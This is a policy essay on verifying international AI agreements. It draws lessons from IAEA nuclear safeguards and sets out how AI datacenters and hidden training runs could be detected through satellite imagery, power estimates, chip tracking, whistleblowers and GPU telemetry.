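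Civilian nuclear work brings a state close to having material for a weapon. Most power stations need enriched uranium, which has a higher share of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium, and the centrifuges that enrich it for fuel can also enrich it for weapons. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant can separate it. Since the equipment is lawful, inspectors have to check what happens to the material. They count and weigh containers, take samples, and leave cameras and seals in place between visits. They return every one, three or twelve months, depending on how fast a state could turn the material into a weapon.

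Inspectors aim to notice if a "significant quantity" of nuclear material goes missing, which is roughly enough for one bomb (8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium). For the most sensitive material, they measure enough randomly chosen containers to have a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion. Sampling AI chips from Shavit's directory works the same way and has the same weakness, since a random sample can only include what is on the list.

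This has worked for declared facilities. Baker finds that in about 50 years, no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under such an agreement. States that wanted a bomb built undeclared facilities instead.

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq, which had appeared to be in full compliance, had been running a secret weapons programme. The Washington Institute puts the programme's budget at $10–15 billion and its staff at about 20,000. Some of the work took place in buildings next to the ones inspectors had been visiting. Iraq's revised 1991 declaration still left out the sites it had built specifically for the programme, and inspectors relied partly on information from other governments to find them.

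The IAEA faced practical as well as legal limits. It describes its agreements as covering all of a state's nuclear material, declared or not, but the system it had developed by the early 1990s had little ability to check that a declaration was complete. According to experts cited by Baker, negotiators had assumed that intelligence agencies would find secret plants and report them, that most states couldn't build a complete nuclear fuel cycle of their own, and that governments would never accept inspectors with far-reaching access. The fuel-cycle assumption was reasonable when negotiators made it, but the agreements were hard to change once it stopped being true. Shavit's exemption for gaming cards rests on a similar assumption, that nobody can do large training runs without fast links.

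### What the agency can do now

The IAEA responded with Programme 93+2, named for its start in 1993 and its two-year timetable. The timetable slipped, and in December 1996 a committee was due to reconvene the next month to consider the programme's proposals (van Moyland, 1996, *The IAEA's Safeguards Programme '93+2'*).

The IAEA concluded that its existing agreements already allowed it to ask for facility designs earlier and to take environmental samples, and it began doing both. Other measures needed new legal authority, so in 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a template that each state has to adopt separately. More than half of the states without nuclear weapons have adopted it, including most of those that use a lot of nuclear material.

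The protocol also requires a state to declare its uranium mines and mills, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, centrifuge factories, closed facilities, and the other buildings on a nuclear site (where Iraq had hidden some of its work). A secret plant has to get its supplies from somewhere, so each extra declaration gives inspectors another chance to spot a contradiction. For instance, if nuclear waste contains less plutonium than it should, somebody may have taken the rest to a secret reprocessing plant.

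Inspectors also gain "complementary access", the right to visit these places outside the routine schedule with 24 hours' notice. They can ask to visit any other location in the country, under tighter conditions. There, they start with environmental sampling and can use other methods only if the samples don't settle the question. A state that can't let them in must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them some other way, such as by opening a neighbouring site. Baker attributes these limits to governments' worries about intrusion and about whether their constitutions would allow such visits.

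In environmental sampling, inspectors wipe a surface with a cloth and send it to a laboratory, which looks for particles of nuclear material. Enrichment scatters distinctive particles that are very difficult to remove completely from a building, so inspectors can learn something about work that stopped years earlier.

The IAEA began using satellite images in the 1990s, and Wagman and Nicula-Golovei's *The Evolution of Safeguards Technology* lists the identification of possible undeclared activities as one of their routine uses. Some governments also volunteer trade data to the agency, including exports of uranium ore concentrate and shipping routes.

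Analysts then assess the country as a whole, roughly once a year. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) says this "state evaluation" uses three streams of information: what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, from news articles to tips from other governments. The analysts compare each stream with the others. To escape notice, a false declaration has to agree with the trade records, satellite images and samples, which becomes harder as the state has to provide more detail.

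### Who noticed first

Baker lists seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while they were parties to the treaty. Four of them (Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria) built secret facilities under ordinary safeguards agreements, and the agency didn't notice them.

North Korea is the main case in which inspections themselves exposed a serious violation. In 1992, during their first inspections under the country's new safeguards agreement, inspectors found that only a few years earlier it had processed more plutonium than it had declared. Baker adds that tips from other states helped them conclude that North Korea was probably hiding facilities too. When the agency asked for a special inspection to resolve the discrepancy, North Korea refused and, in 1993, threatened to leave the treaty, as the Washington Institute recounts. It later left, and tested a bomb in 2006.

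The agency now monitors North Korea only from outside the country. In June 2025 it reported that a reactor "likely continues" to operate and that a new building resembled a known enrichment site, according to UN News (2025). The agency can learn quite a lot through remote observation, but it can rarely be certain of its conclusions.

An exiled opposition group publicly revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, about two years after construction began. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control analyst whom Baker cites, has argued that the group didn't discover the site itself, which would make a government's intelligence service the likelier source. Iran said it hadn't missed the deadline for reporting the plant, because the rule it then followed required a report only 180 days before nuclear material was brought in. A stricter version of the rule requires a state to report a new plant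 as soon as it decides to build. Anyone writing a rule that requires datacenters to be declared would have to choose between similar deadlines, and a developer can fill an empty hall with chips much faster than a state can build an enrichment plant.

Fordow, a smaller enrichment plant inside a mountain, became public in September 2009. Iran mentioned it to the IAEA in a letter, probably because it had learned that the plant had been discovered. A few days later, the American, British and French leaders announced that their intelligence services had been watching it for years.

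Israeli intelligence identified a building in Syria's eastern desert, near Deir Ezzor, as a reactor, and Israel bombed it in September 2007. The IAEA concluded only in 2011 that the building had "very likely" been an undeclared reactor. Part of its evidence was that Syria's atomic energy body had bought large quantities of the mineral barite between 2002 and 2006, supposedly to shield hospital treatment rooms. But the shipping documents gave its purpose as acid filtration, and Syria stopped the deliveries after the bombing. If the barite was for the reactor, the project was at least five years old when Israel bombed the building.

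The rest of the programme stayed hidden for almost two more decades. Syria's new government, which came to power after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, reported a site to the agency in July 2026. Inspectors found about 73 tons of natural uranium metal there, including 55 tons of fuel rods, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*. The agency could then confirm that the old government had failed to report a reactor under construction, a fuel factory and a store. Anyone who believed the reactor existed had good reason to suspect that there was fuel for it, but that wasn't enough to find the fuel. In September, Farrey (2026), in *Syria*, told the IAEA's board that Britain was still waiting to hear where the material had come from.

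Iran is also the best example of the newer tools working. While Iran was applying the Additional Protocol, the agency asked to take samples at three suspected sites, at least some of which other governments had told it about. All three contained particles of processed uranium, which Iran struggled to explain.

Apart from North Korea's false accounts, most of these cases started with tips from intelligence agencies. Baker considers such tips irreplaceable because the IAEA has no comprehensive process for finding undeclared sites. It has no spies and can't intercept messages. Its inspectors can follow up a tip by collecting samples, which are much harder for other countries to dismiss than a rival government's claims, which they may suspect are false or self-serving.

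Baker knows of no major failure by the Additional Protocol, and of no state that tried to build or operate a secret fuel-cycle plant while under one. This may be because the protocol deters cheating, or because adoption is voluntary and states planning to cheat don't sign (Syria still hasn't adopted it). Even in states that have adopted the protocol, the IAEA often can't yet rule out undeclared material or activities. For 2021, it was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol.

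### Iran in late 2026

When a state stops cooperating, the IAEA may know hardly more about a declared plant than about a secret one, as has happened in Iran. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day. The visit never took place because Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network.

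Inspectors' access in Iran narrowed in stages. The IAEA (2025) reported in November that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites. In March 2026, after a second war had begun on 28 February, they still had access to undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones (IAEA, 2026). Speaking for four Western governments in September, Farrey (2026) told the board in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* that inspectors had not entered any declared facility since June. Inspectors entered the Bushehr power station a few days later, and Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that those were the only inspections in Iran that quarter.

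Inspectors can verify the fuel at Bushehr, which is enriched to 4.5% and comes from Russia, but not Iran's stock of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which they would normally check every month. If all of it were at 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the significant quantity. IAEA head Rafael Grossi has said the stock could be enough for up to ten bombs. The agency has lost what it calls continuity of knowledge. If inspectors return, they will have to establish again what exists and where, and work out what happened while they were away.

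Iran says monitoring can't proceed while the United States is threatening to attack its nuclear sites. It also objects to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and insists that the agency keep its findings confidential, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The four governments answer that a state can't suspend its safeguards obligations under any circumstances. Even if they are right, a government that expects its declarations to become a list of targets has a reason not to make them. Governments could have the same worry about a directory of datacenters.

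### Inspections at short notice

Treaties outside the IAEA system also allow short-notice visits to suspected sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can request a "challenge inspection" at any location in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours. Under the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, at least 30 of the 51 council members would have to vote in favour of an inspection. A suspected violator could therefore block a visit more easily under the test ban treaty, because abstentions would count against the inspection.

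No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. The power to request one may still deter violations, but using it means publicly accusing another member, which is embarrassing if inspectors find nothing. The IAEA's complementary access is milder, and the agency can use it without accusing anyone.

The missile treaties between Washington and Moscow were narrower. Each side could make between 10 and 28 inspections a year, depending on the treaty, but only at sites the other side had declared. Each looked for secret sites by "national technical means", its own ways of observing the other from outside, such as satellites. The treaties therefore banned each side from jamming satellites or putting nets over mobile missiles. An agreement on datacenters could similarly ban operators from disguising cooling equipment.

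An inspector who reached a suspected datacenter a day after giving notice would probably still find the hardware, because nobody can quietly remove thousands of gaming cards and their switches overnight. But an operator can stop a training run in seconds and erase the weights soon afterwards, so the inspector could establish what the datacenter is capable of more easily than what it has been used for.

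### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Baker thinks that the main obstacles to verifying an AI treaty could be manageable, given enough preparation, because states accepted similar burdens in the nuclear case. They disclosed sensitive locations and let foreigners stand near secret equipment. The IAEA's whole verification budget was about $150 million in 2022, and Baker roughly estimates that inspecting datacenters would cost a similar amount or less. But the argument concerns specialised AI chips with monitoring built in, and the cost estimate assumes that ordinary chips can't be used to get around the rules. That assumption is in doubt for low-interconnect hardware.

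Nuclear inspectors start from a controlled material, uranium, which every enrichment plant needs and states already have to account for. A directory would account for AI chips in a similar way, and might work better, since far fewer companies make advanced chips than produce or process uranium. No similar accounts exist for gaming cards. A very large order might attract attention, as the barite did, but a patient buyer could split it among many shops.

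AI training also leaves no residue for inspectors to swab, and Baker finds no obvious counterpart to environmental sampling. The closest equivalent is the chip log in Shavit's scheme, which gaming cards don't keep. In Iran, samples revealed uranium at sites where the suspicious work may have ended long before. But if an operator erased the drives in a hall of gaming cards, an inspector might find no physical sign of which calculations the cards had performed.

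The number of innocent sites is an even bigger problem. States generally have no peaceful reason to hide a nuclear facility, so finding a hidden one is strong evidence of a violation. Datacenters, however, are common and lawful. Suppose a country has 1,000 large datacenters, two of which host forbidden training runs. Analysts who classify both guilty and innocent sites correctly 95% of the time will probably flag those two, along with about 50 innocent ones. Inspectors would then have more than 50 buildings to visit, and training leaves no particles for them to sample.

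Requiring every datacenter above a certain size to be registered would help, because an unregistered one would be in breach whatever it was computing. The Additional Protocol similarly requires states to declare centrifuge factories, even though they are legal. A register wouldn't catch a developer who declared a datacenter but lied about the work inside, so inspectors would still need a way to check what the datacenter was computing.

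Secret nuclear programs and secret AI training runs both need scarce equipment, electricity and trained people. A big cluster is probably easier to spot by its electricity use than a centrifuge plant, which needs fairly little power for its importance. Staff are a weaker clue. Iraq employed about 20,000 people in its secret nuclear program without the IAEA finding out. The open-source Marin project began training its 535-billion-parameter model with ten full-time employees, and a secret training run with so few people would have far fewer potential whistleblowers.

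The nuclear record may be least encouraging on timing. Natanz had been under construction for about two years when it became public, and Syria's reactor had probably been under way for five years or more when Israel bombed it. Both discoveries still came before either state had a weapon. Apertus, by contrast, took roughly three months to train. If inspectors arrived two years after a run like that, the developer would already have copied the weights elsewhere, and closing the datacenter would not recover them. Inspectors would need to find the site of a forbidden run within weeks, or before the chips were switched on.

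Krawec maps 24 of the IAEA's tools to possible counterparts for AI and discusses three in detail. The most feasible is an equivalent of the agency's Open Source Information System, a database that collects news, scientific papers, social media posts and company announcements. Software updates it twice a day, tags each item by country and facility, and ranks the items by relevance. Analysts then correct the tags, which takes them between five minutes and an hour a day. Independent researchers could build an AI version without any government's permission, and it could include data on patents and shipments of computing hardware.

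Voluntary reporting by developers gets a medium rating because companies already publish some safety information but can stop at any time. A compulsory hardware inventory gets a low rating because no international body has the power to demand it. Operators would privately report all the chips, memory, cooling systems and networking equipment in a datacenter, much as each nuclear facility sends the IAEA an itemised list of its nuclear material. The inventory would be the most useful of the three against a cluster of gaming cards, since it would include both the cards and the switches joining them. The public database is much easier to create, but it mainly contains what people have chosen to publish. The IAEA gets more from its own database because it can compare the contents with declarations and inspection results, and AI has no equivalent of either yet.

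If a developer gathers slow-link chips in one building, much of the nuclear model could still apply. Governments could require a declaration, look for buildings missing from the register, share tips, and send inspectors to specific addresses. If the chips are scattered over homes and small offices, most of these measures stop working. Baker suggests inspecting only datacenters, not households, to protect privacy. Even without that limit, the right to visit any location in a country doesn't help much if inspectors don't know which of several million addresses to visit.

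## Finding AI datacenters from outside

Nuclear inspectors have mostly relied on intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites, but for large AI datacenters, the research organisation Epoch AI now publishes locations in a database. The database began in November 2025 as the Frontier Data Centers Hub. By late November 2026 it covered 96 sites, with estimates of each one's power, computing capacity and cost.

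The researchers work mostly from sources that anybody can buy or look up, so a government with its own satellites and spies should be able to do better. But hardly any of these companies were trying to avoid notice, and many had announced their sites in press releases. The database is therefore good evidence of how well outsiders can measure a datacenter, but weaker evidence of how well they could find one that its owner kept quiet about.

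### From a cleared field to a number of chips

A search usually starts with a lead, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* mentions company announcements, news stories, commercial databases and social media posts as sources. The New York Times alerted the researchers to Amazon datacenters in Mississippi. They knew that some were in Madison County, so they searched satellite images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings on it because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. The researchers also found Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for a Meta datacenter in a business park.

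From above, a datacenter looks much like a warehouse or a factory, so analysts tell them apart by the equipment outside. Modern AI chips produce so much heat that the cooling units, rectangular boxes with fans on top, usually have to stand beside the building or on its roof. Backup generators sit in rows along the walls, and a nearby substation connects the site to the grid. A building of the same size with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists report by a contributor to Epoch AI's project.

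The cooling units also provide the estimate of power. Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so the amount of heat a building can get rid of indicates how much power its chips can draw. Epoch AI took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how a unit's capacity depends on its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it covers. The rest is arithmetic:

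IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the electricity that goes to the computers. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's total power divided by its IT power. Unless it has better information, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

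For one building at Google's datacenter in Omaha, Nebraska, the model's estimate of cooling capacity is close to one based on a permit document. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, from which the model calculates a capacity of 210.5 MW. The permit document gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

American datacenters normally need an air quality permit because their diesel generators pollute the air, and the application lists the generators and their capacity. Companies often install enough backup power to run the whole site, so this capacity can help estimate the site's total power. The estimate is less reliable for the largest AI datacenters, which increasingly have less backup. The researchers compare the permit, which records what the company planned to build, with a recent image to see what it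 has installed.

Epoch AI estimates the number of chips in a datacenter by dividing its IT power by the power each chip needs, including the chip's share of the server and network. Often nobody outside the company knows which chips are in the building, so Epoch AI assumes the owner installed the chips it was buying one quarter earlier. It then converts the result into H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same peak speed.

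That assumption would fail for a hall full of gaming cards, because it relies on estimates of who bought which AI chips. The power estimate would still hold, since cooling towers work the same way whatever produces the heat. An analyst could therefore learn that a building can draw 50 MW without knowing what hardware is inside.

### Eight buildings in Abilene

One of the best-documented sites is Stargate Abilene in Texas, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* follows it from 31 May 2024, when workers began clearing land for the first two of eight buildings. Building 1 was fully running around 26 September 2025, about 16 months later. Epoch AI inferred the date partly from a satellite image in which the building and its equipment looked finished and cars were parked in neat rows outside, while Building 2 still had lorries and construction machinery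 around it. A few days later, the site's developer, Crusoe, announced that the first phase was live.

Crusoe reported that each building supports 103 MW of IT power. Epoch AI thinks Building 1 holds about 50,000 chips of the generation after the H100. Each chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the building has around 125,000 H100-equivalents (the published estimate is 127,000). The eight buildings total 824 MW and 1,019,000 H100-equivalents.

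Epoch AI has six separate sources for the total power of one building, including cooling and other overheads. Their figures range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI considers 147 MW the most trustworthy. The whole campus would draw about 1.2 GW at full capacity, or 1.5 GW if the highest figure were right. These estimates are precise enough for almost any rule about datacenter size.

The dates are less certain. On 10 September 2026 Oracle said it had delivered six of the buildings, totaling 618 MW, but it gave no date for the last two. Epoch AI estimated early November, because Building 8 looked in March the way Building 3 had looked the previous September, and Building 3 seemed to have started about seven months after that. But the page with that estimate also dates Building 3's start to late May, a gap of eight months, which would put Building 8 in late November. A difference of a few weeks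 hardly matters for charting the industry's growth, but it matters more to an inspector because some training runs take only a couple of months.

Abilene is easier to assess than most sites because so many companies have talked about it. The real capacity of a site's cooling equipment could in principle be half or double what Epoch AI's model predicts, but where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, its predictions were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Further analysis suggests that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4. The worst errors come from misidentifying the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

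### Checking what companies declare

The Federation of American Scientists' report tests the method on two sites by comparing the owners' statements with the images. At xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, the cooling equipment implied between 200 and 500 MW, and the published figure was 300 MW. The substations allowed a more precise estimate. The local utility had published the capacities of two of them, 8 MW and 150 MW. A third looked about as big as the larger one, suggesting another 150 MW, which the utility's later statements confirmed.

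Colossus is also a small example of outsiders enforcing a declared limit. xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a chartered aeroplane showed 35 in April 2025. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones. By October, when it had approval for 15 permanent turbines, a satellite image showed 12. A treaty inspector would similarly compare a document with a count, though the turbines counted here stood in the open.

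At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, the datacenter company Khazna said on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of its 100 MW facility were complete. An image from 3 April shows that the foundations were still unfinished, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. (Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures".)

The Federation of American Scientists concludes that satellite images are better for tracking a datacenter's construction than its activity after it opens. Before the roof goes on, an analyst may be able to estimate how many rows of racks the building will hold. Once it opens, the outside barely changes, and the main sign of activity is parked cars. The Federation also considers images poorly suited to finding unknown datacenters, because the buildings can be too generic to recognise without a lead.

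For large campuses, this partly solves the problem of late discovery in the nuclear cases. Construction at Abilene was visible for 16 months before the first building was running, so inspectors could have arrived before any training began. They would have much less warning if a developer put chips into an existing building.

### How much of the world's computing this covers

The Epoch AI database covered an estimated 46% of the world's deployed AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. In September the estimate was 44%, from 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

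The interval is so wide because nobody knows the total. Epoch AI takes its total from estimates of chip sales, so it has to count chips to tell how much it missed when looking for buildings. The 96 sites in the late-November version had 15.1 GW of IT power. If the rest of the world's AI chips use about as much power for the same computing, Epoch AI has yet to locate about 18 GW, though the true amount could be anywhere from 4 to 35 GW.

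Most of this gap probably consists of ordinary datacenters that nobody is hiding. The project prioritises the largest sites, mostly covers the United States, and generally leaves out datacenters that opened before 2024. It also misses many sites below 100 MW, which together could hold a lot of computing power. A regulator looking for one hidden cluster would therefore have to distinguish it from many gigawatts of ordinary datacenters that the project doesn't list.

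Datacenters in China are harder to assess from outside, because permits are often not available online and substations tend to be inside buildings. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) point out in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of China's total datacenter capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their commercial database tracks more than 1,000 Chinese facilities with a combined capacity of over 24 GW, for AI and all other uses. Outsiders can therefore compile a long list of buildings in China, but it is difficult to work out what is inside them.

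*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) is the most detailed public attempt to study an AI datacenter from outside. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. One zone has far fewer cooling towers than the others, so Cottier and Bye assumed that it holds ordinary servers and excluded it. The remaining four finished buildings had enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power. To tell whether they were running, Cottier and Bye looked for water vapour above the towers and for coloured ghosts around the fans, which indicate that the blades were turning when the satellite took the picture.

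Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the three buildings that seemed to be in use had 170 MW of IT power, allowing for a report that only about 76% of the racks in the area were occupied. From Huawei's chip sales four months before each building opened, it estimates that they held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model. Together these are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

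Only two other Chinese sites seemed likely to match Horinger. One, also in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes ByteDance only as "possibly" the owner of the chips. At Cottier and Bye's figure of 0.76 H100s per chip, that is about 160,000 of Huawei's 910C, China's main AI chip. Adding Horinger brings the total to roughly 270,000, while Huawei had sold 907,000 by the end of March 2026. Two of the largest known sites in the country would therefore account for less than a third of the 910Cs sold.

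### Heat, electricity, paperwork and people

Satellite photographs are one of several ways to find AI datacenters from outside. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect unauthorised datacenters or training runs. Five of them can be used without the suspected state's permission, and most of these rely on evidence that a camera can't capture.

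Infrared sensors can detect a datacenter's heat, which Wasil and colleagues consider difficult to mask. The sensors are improving, and a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 takes thermal images at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists thinks this is probably enough to show useful detail on individual buildings. Nobody has yet published a systematic test of thermal imaging on datacenters, and many factories are also hot, so heat alone may not identify a datacenter.

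Electricity records might give a better estimate of how much a site is being used, since cooling equipment only indicates the site's capacity. Investigators could estimate how many operations a datacenter had performed from the energy it had consumed, which they might get from meters or by spying on the grid. Wasil and colleagues warn that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. Investigators would also need to know which hardware the site uses, because the work AI chips do per watt increases about 1.6-fold each year.

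Governments can also track hardware purchases. Customs records would show a surge of chip imports into a region whose declared datacenters didn't need them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a public database that combines customs and production data to estimate where the world's AI chips are. Banks could report unusually large hardware purchases, as American banks already report suspicious transactions. In the early 2010s, one such report led to the discovery of an international bribery scheme and the seizure of over $100 million.

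People who work at a datacenter, deliver to it or live nearby could also report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three whistleblowers shared $83 million for exposing the misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch, which settled the case for $415 million in 2016. A state that was breaking a treaty could try to stop its employees from talking to outsiders, so Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly interview them in person.

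Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, organise such methods into six layers, each meant to provide separate evidence that a state is complying. Three use hardware: security features inside AI chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements to these layers.

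They want several layers because a verification system is only as good as its weakest part. It has to check that declared training runs are what the developer says they are, that known datacenters aren't doing anything else, and that there are no hidden datacenters or large scattered collections of chips. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations in declared datacenters but only 20% of hidden datacenters, a developer who wanted to cheat would build a hidden one, and the overall chance of detection would be 20%.

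The hardware layers can't be attached to chips that nobody has found, so evidence of hidden sites has to come from records of where chips went or from people who know about the sites. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soon because they need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues say their effectiveness is unclear. It depends on how many people know about a site and how loyal they are.

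### The case for tracking chips instead

Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments should focus on tracking AI chips rather than searching for datacenters. Most datacenters have nothing to do with AI, which accounted for less than 20% of the industry's power use when the paper was written. Inspectors visiting a datacenter would have to check which chips it had anyway, so it would be simpler to track the chips from the start. Monitoring AI chip production would involve fewer than 20 factories, whereas there are hundreds or thousands of medium and large datacenters, some of which run classified government networks.

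Their most serious argument is that a cluster can be big enough to matter and still too small to notice. They take a site with 5,000 H100s, which needs about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 can perform 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. At 16 bits, a more cautious choice for training, it manages half as many. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they reach 40% of their peak speed:

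5,000 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

At that rate, the site would reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 58 days, or in 29 days if it could train with 8-bit numbers throughout. These figures are slightly optimistic, since 5,000 chips running at the speed the Apertus team got from each of its chips would take about 75 days.

The table compares this site with Stargate Abilene on the same assumptions.

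| | 5,000 H100s | Stargate Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Power for the computers | 6 MW | 824 MW |
| H100-equivalents | 5,000 | 1,019,000 |
| Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | 58 days | 7 hours |
| Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | 19 months | 3 days |

Abilene is a gigawatt-scale campus and would be easy to spot. A 1 GW site uses as much electricity as around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The smaller site, at 6 MW, is far below the 50 to 100 MW that the Federation of American Scientists gives as the minimum for its methods. Each of the Omaha cooling towers can remove about 30 MW of heat, so a fifth of one tower's capacity would be enough to cool the smaller site. Around 500 datacenters worldwide already had more than 10 MW in 2023, and a 6 MW site would look like many ordinary datacenters.

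Satellite images are also too infrequent, either because satellites pass over too rarely or because analysts buy too few images. The high-resolution images of Horinger and Abilene that Epoch AI relies on are often two months or more apart, so a 58-day training run could begin and end between two of them.

For bigger runs, a developer could combine several such sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s spread across 20 datacenters. They suppose this might cost 30% more than using one large datacenter, an increase that a state determined to break an agreement could afford. Training experiments since then make the example more plausible. Google found little loss of quality when training across eight separate groups of chips, though nobody has published a frontier-scale run over slow links.

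### What a hidden cluster still needs

Splitting a run among many sites creates more chances of discovery. If each of the 20 sites independently had a 5% chance of being noticed, the chance that investigators would notice at least one would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. At 1% per site, it would be 18%. The sites wouldn't be fully independent, since they would share a buyer, some engineers and a budget. This could help investigators, because a single engineer who talked might expose all 20. But a state that could keep the first site secret could probably do the same for the rest.

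The purchases are also large. Epoch AI estimates that servers and networks cost $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so equipment would cost about $160 million for a 6 MW site and over $3 billion for 20 such sites. A bank or customs office might easily notice spending on that scale, but companies all over the world are making similar purchases for lawful reasons.

Chip records would make the search much easier. If a directory showed that a country had received 100,000 AI chips, and inspectors could find only 80,000 in its declared datacenters, they would know that 20,000 were missing, that these needed around 24 MW, and who had last owned them. They could question the sellers and inspect particular buildings at short notice. Cottier and Bye did a rough version of this when they checked that their estimate for Horinger was plausible given Huawei's total sales. Scher and Thiergart recommend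 monitoring both chips and datacenters, but expect monitoring chips to be more reliable.

None of this helps much against a single site of 5,000 chips that only needs to pass a fixed threshold, because it has no sister sites to expose it. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to runs that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, so this run would be at the bottom of the range they hope to catch. They also suggest that a limit of hundreds of thousands of chips might be practical, which would let this run through entirely. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is therefore already hard to enforce by looking for buildings, and it gets harder each year as chips need less power for the same work.

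The advice to track chips would not help if training moved to gaming cards, because no directory covers them. Gaming cards that matched 5,000 H100s would use more than twice as much power, but still far too little to stand out in a satellite image. By Nvidia's specifications, an RTX 4090 draws up to 450 watts and does about a sixth as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100. Matching the H100s would therefore take around 30,000 cards, which would draw up to 13.5 MW, not counting the computers that hold them or the cooling.

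However, training a frontier model in 100 days with as much compute as Grok 4 used would take about 146,000 H100s at the same 40% utilisation, or nearly 900,000 gaming cards drawing almost 400 MW. If the cards were all in one place, the site would be bigger than the first Colossus, and the methods that worked in Memphis and Abilene should work there. Analysts would probably misjudge what kind of chips the site held, but they would certainly know where to send an inspector.

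If the same cards were scattered over thousands of homes and offices, no single address would use enough power to attract attention. Scher and Thiergart call this a major problem for verification that would be hard to reduce without intruding on people's privacy. They still expect that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would detect any large-scale attempt to pool consumer hardware. That seems right for a project that has to recruit its participants. Covenant-72B attracted contributors by paying them and letting anyone join, so anyone could also observe the project.

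## Telling training from other work in a known datacenter

Inspectors who find a datacenter still know little about what its chips are doing. The same H100s can train a new model, answer users' questions with an old one, or simulate the weather, and usually only the training would break a rule. Inspectors could identify the work by reading the software, but few operators would show outsiders their models and their customers' data. Researchers have therefore tried to recognise training from its side effects, such as how much power a chip draws and how that changes from second to second.

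*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026) is the first systematic attempt to measure how well this works when the operator is trying to hide the training.

### What the classifier measures

Nvidia's chips have hardware counters that can be read through a standard software library. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of them once a second: how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction through the chip's PCIe slot. Reading them doesn't slow the chip down or reveal anything about the weights or the training data. A more detailed method that Rahman and Tajdari cite makes the monitored work take at least 13 times as long, which no datacenter would accept.

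Training looks different from running a finished model because it also involves working out how to correct the weights. By the usual rule of thumb, training uses six FLOP per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. Running a finished model uses only the first two, so training takes about three times as much computing, and roughly three times as much energy, for the same amount of text.

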